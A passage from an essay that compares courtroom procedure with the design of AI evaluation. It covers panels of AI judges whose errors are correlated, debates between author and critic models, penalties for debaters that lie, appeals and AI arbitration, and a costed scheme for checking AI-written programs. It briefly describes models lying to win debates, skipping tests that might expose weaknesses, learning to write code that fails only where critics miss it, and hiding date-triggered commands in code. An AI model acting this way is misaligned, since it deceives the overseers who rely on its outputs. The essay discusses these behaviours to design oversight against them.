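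The harm from each kind of mistake determines the standard of proof, as in the threshold formula for courts. If the standard is 0.9, a judge model that outputs 90% confidence has to be right about 90% of the time. Developers can check this only on questions with known answers.

Counting votes instead can badly overstate the evidence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine AI models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, a unanimous verdict would have been right 99.99% of the time. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, which barely meets a 90% standard.

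### Giving both sides the same means

Using two copies of one model avoids the gap between lawyers that Philadelphia's defendants faced. But the contest may still be unequal, because attacking a solution can be easier than defending it, as the DeepMind researchers found before they limited the critic's words. Designers can test for this with questions whose answers they know. If the critic wins against correct solutions nearly as often as against wrong ones, it needs tighter limits, even if the defender doesn't. Courts can't adjust their rules this way because they rarely know who should have won.

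### Making each side hand things over

Discovery works badly when nobody outside a company knows what is missing. In AI evaluation, the designers control the debaters' computer, so they can record every test a program's author runs and give the whole record to the critic and the judge. An author whose program passed three tests and failed seven could not show only the passes. A judge who knows the record is complete can also treat a test the author never ran as a gap in the author's case.

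This would be a big improvement on discovery, though debate experiments don't seem to have tested it. But a model can avoid running tests that seem likely to reveal a weakness, and a failure may be as hard to find in a record of ten thousand tests as in a truckload of documents from opposing counsel.

Evaluators also need to keep records. Yang and colleagues had pairs of AI judges discuss their verdicts for up to three rounds. When the smallest judge worked with a much stronger one, accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the last. But the software recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict, so some of the improvement may have come from later rounds replacing unreadable answers. Nobody can check how much, because the software didn't save the original replies.

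### Punishing false statements

A threat to punish lying works only if somebody is likely to discover the lie and the liar has something to lose. Wang and colleagues note that penalties deter less online than in court, because a banned user can open a new account. An AI debater in training can't escape penalties this way, since every penalty lowers the reward it learns from.

But the penalty has to depend on a reliable check. Suppose a lie raises a debater's chance of winning by 30 percentage points and a check catches one lie in ten. To deter lying, the penalty must then be worth more than three wins. If the check also wrongly flags 2% of true statements, a debater that makes twenty true statements loses at least 1.2 wins on average. That is more than it can gain from the debate, so it would learn to say very little.

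The best basis for a penalty is a check with almost no false alarms, such as matching a quotation against the source or running a program. The story experiments used software to mark genuine quotations, and Boudreau and McCubbins found that penalties improved people's testimony. Telling a model to be honest is much less effective, as the DeepMind "Honest Broker" showed.

### Nine judges who make the same mistakes

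Courts use juries and panels of appeal judges partly so that one person's mistake doesn't decide the case. They also remove judges who have a stake in the outcome. AI evaluation needs similar rules, since Awuni and colleagues found that each model family's judges supported answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did. Evaluators can easily keep a model from judging answers from its own family, but finding several judges that make different mistakes is much harder.

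Suppose each judge is wrong with probability e. Let r be the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the judges always go wrong together. The share of K judges who are wrong on a question then has variance

e(1 − e) × [1 + (K − 1)r] / K

With independent judges, r is 0 and the variance is e(1 − e)/K. A panel with correlated errors therefore varies as much as a panel of

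K / [1 + (K − 1)r]

independent judges. If r is 0.7, nine judges are worth 9/6.6, or about 1.4. Adding more hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.43.

Several 2026 studies measured how high the correlation is in practice. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels of small open models with panels of leading commercial ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and instructions to check labels for online shopping.

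| Panel | Error correlation | Number of independent judges it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Five answers from the same Qwen3 model (Yang and colleagues) | 0.94 to 0.97 | About 1.0 |
| Five answers from the same MiniMax model (Yang and colleagues) | 0.66 to 0.71 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
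| 21 combinations of model and instructions (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small open models, each with two sets of instructions (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |

A correlation of 0.7 is thus typical of asking one MiniMax model repeatedly, and using different models usually gives a lower one. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors with each other as three Gemini models did. Pairing a leading model with a small open one reduced the correlation to 0.07.

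But a more independent panel can be less accurate. On the same 400 comparisons, the three leading models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, yet their majority was right 93.3% of the time. The ten small-model judges were equivalent to about 3.8 but were right only 60.3% of the time, with ties counted as wrong. A mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3%.

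Sometimes a panel does little or no better than a single judge. Kohli's panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On another set, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and the best model 84.2%. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found that voting among three good small models added only 0.06 percentage points, and that letting judges debate each other lowered accuracy in every arrangement they tried. But in *SynthAVE*, the panel outperformed every individual judge.

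Shared errors also distort comparisons between AI systems. Ten judges voting on 100 questions produce 1,000 votes, but not 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. Hossain and colleagues looked at comparisons where a test that counted each question once found no statistically significant difference. Treating every vote as separate evidence made a difference look significant in up to 28% of them. They recommend using a small set of questions with trusted answers to see which mistakes the judges share. A developer could then add the judge whose mistakes differ most from the others', as long as it isn't wrong too often.

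### Letting the loser appeal

An appeal gives a second decision-maker a chance to correct the first. In AI evaluation, the second decision-maker could be a stronger model or a person. Kohli describes Trust or Escalate, a system by Jung and colleagues that sends a case to a human reviewer when a model's confidence in its verdict is too low. Unlike an appeal, this relies on the first judge to identify which of its verdicts are uncertain.

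If appeals carried no penalty, every losing debater would appeal. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and every appeal deducts 0.2. A debater then has reason to appeal only if it estimates the chance of reversal at above 20%, so evaluators can treat an appeal as some evidence of an error. But a debater won't appeal over a flaw it missed, so evaluators also need to review a random sample of unchallenged verdicts.

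The reviewer also needs to know how the first decision was made. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an arbitrator's award for relying too heavily on AI. The article raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance if the AI had not made obvious mistakes, such as inventing sources.

### An AI courtroom

Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, built an evaluator that compares two answers to the same question using most of the roles in a courtroom. AI advocates argue for each answer, an AI judge scores their arguments, and AI jurors read the transcript and vote. In the quick version, three advocates for each answer write separately in a single round. In the slower version, each answer has one advocate, and the two respond to each other until the scores settle or the budget runs out.

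Each juror plays a character, such as a retired ethics professor or a technology entrepreneur, in the hope that different characters will make different mistakes. On MT-Bench, a standard set of conversational questions, the quick version agreed with human judgments 85.1% of the time and the slower one 86.3%, compared with 72.5% for a single AI judge. The slower version cost $0.47 per evaluation, about five times as much as the single judge.

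Harrasse and colleagues also varied the jury in the quick version.

| Jury | Agreement with human judgments |
|---|---|
| One juror, no character | 72.5% |
| One juror with a character | 74.8% |
| Five jurors, no characters | 81.3% |
| Five jurors with characters | 85.1% |

Most of the improvement came from adding jurors. One juror without a character did no better than the ordinary single judge, so there is little reason to credit the advocates with any of the gain. The size of the jury's effect is puzzling, because all the jurors were the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, and Yang and colleagues found that repeated votes from one model barely helped.

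Agreement with human judgments is a reasonable test for questions of taste, but people can prefer an answer that is wrong. The characters raised agreement by 5.7 percentage points on subjective tasks and by only 0.5 on coding, mathematics and factual questions. A character such as a retired ethics professor has little relevant expertise for judging whether a program works.

### Letting users present their own evidence

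Wang and colleagues' 2025 proposal would make the handling of online harassment reports more adversarial by having users gather the evidence and human moderators decide. Currently, someone who reports harassment in a private conversation has to choose between handing over more of the conversation, which may include intimate pictures, and risking that the moderator won't believe the complaint.

Under the proposal, users would have more control over which messages they disclose, but would have to disclose enough for a fair decision. The platform would confirm that forwarded messages were genuine. Tools that collect evidence automatically could preserve a trustworthy record of where it came from. Disappearing messages and unrecorded calls may leave nothing to forward, so the proposal includes a separate way to report them.

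Wang and colleagues assume that both moderators and users may abuse the system, so they try to limit what the software lets either do. This approach is useful for AI evaluation, where the judge may also be unreliable. But the proposal is only a set of designs, so it doesn't show whether moderators would make better decisions. eBay once ran a community court in which buyers and sellers submitted evidence in turn and other users decided the case. Critics say such systems take a lot of work and can end in stalemate.

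### An AI that drafts the decision

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to accept a decision from someone outside the courts. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) began offering an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes between two parties who argue entirely in writing. According to AAA-ICDR (2025), the AI arbitrator learned from the association's earlier construction awards. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that it learned from more than 1,500 of them.

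The association's own account, AAA's *AI Arbitrator*, describes the procedure.

1. Each party submits its arguments, evidence and legal sources. The AI summarises them, and the parties correct any mistakes.
2. The AI writes summaries of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues, and both parties can comment.
3. A human arbitrator reviews the summaries and comments. The AI then analyses the main issues, and the arbitrator gives it feedback.
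4. The AI drafts an award. The human arbitrator revises it as necessary and issues the final version.

Both parties must agree to use the system. They don't see the AI's analysis of the main issues or its draft award.

The parties are still human partisans, and the AI works for the judge. Their rivalry is useful at the start, because each side has a strong reason to correct a summary that leaves out its best evidence. But the parties don't see the AI's later analysis, which applies the law to the facts and where a mistake could decide the case. Showing it to both parties would let them challenge it, though this would use some of the time saved.

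AAA reports that the system is 20% to 25% faster and 35% to 45% cheaper than ordinary arbitration in such cases, but gives no figure for accuracy. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. National Law Review attributes AAA's figures to early testing, so they probably don't come from completed disputes.

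Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. An arbitrator who starts from a finished draft may check the AI's reasoning instead of deciding the case independently. The AAA could measure this by planting errors in some practice drafts and counting how many the arbitrators catch. A human issues the final award either way, but that is a much weaker safeguard if arbitrators nearly always sign the draft.

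### Checking a program written by AI

Suppose a company wants to use programs written by an AI model, and accepting a wrong program costs it nine times as much as rejecting a right one. The threshold formula sets the standard of proof at 0.9. The burden of proof is on the model that wrote the program, so if the evidence leaves the probability that the program is right below 0.9, the company doesn't use it without a further check.

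The author submits the program with the automatically recorded results of every test it ran. A critic then looks for inputs on which the program fails and can submit up to five, with an explanation of no more than 150 words. A long exchange is unnecessary because judges in Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings nearly always reached the same verdict from the critic's opening statement alone.

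The judge runs the program on each input in a sealed-off part of the computer. It must not rely on either model's claim about the result. If the output clearly violates the specification, the company rejects the program. If the specification is ambiguous, several judge models can vote on what it requires, with a person deciding if they disagree.

The company should reward the critic for finding valid inputs on which the program fails, rather than for winning. Unlike Tirole's minister, the company can describe in advance exactly what evidence it wants. A small penalty for submitting inputs on which the program works will discourage guessing. The critic then has no reason to attack a sound program.

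Suppose 600 of every 1,000 programs are right, and the critic finds a failing input for 80% of the 400 wrong ones. Then 80 wrong programs survive along with the 600 right ones, so 88% of the survivors are right. That is still too low for the company, which would do better to reject every program than to accept all the survivors.

A second critic might help, depending on how much its mistakes differ from the first critic's. If it catches only 10% of the wrong programs the first one missed, the probability rises to 89%, still below the standard. If it catches 60% of them, the probability rises to about 95%.

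The company can also ask a person to review the program. Suppose rejecting a right program costs 1, accepting a wrong one costs 9 and a human review costs 0.5, and assume for simplicity that the reviewer is always right. If the program is right with probability p, the expected cost is p for rejecting it and 9(1 − p) for accepting it. Human review has the lowest expected cost when both of these exceed 0.5, which happens when p is between 0.5 and about 0.944.

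| Procedure | Cost per 1,000 programs if the company accepts survivors | Cost if a person reviews survivors |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 720 | 340 |
| Two critics with similar blind spots | 648 | 336 |
| Two critics with different blind spots | 288 | 316 |

Rejecting everything would cost 600. These figures leave out the cost of running the critics. With one critic, or two similar ones, a person should review every program that survives. With two sufficiently different critics, the company can accept the survivors without a review. A review that cost more than 0.9 would never be worthwhile, because accepting or rejecting the program without one would always be cheaper.

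These percentages are invented. A company would have to measure its own on programs it already knows to be right or wrong, and keep measuring, because an author model that trains on the verdicts may learn to write programs that fail only on inputs the critics tend to miss. Some flaws, such as a hidden command that takes effect on a particular date, may never show up in an ordinary test.

Reviewers should therefore check a random sample of accepted programs. With the two different critics, they should expect about five wrong programs in a sample of 100. Six or seven could easily be bad luck, but if they find twelve, the company should go back to reviewing every accepted program until it knows what the critics are missing.
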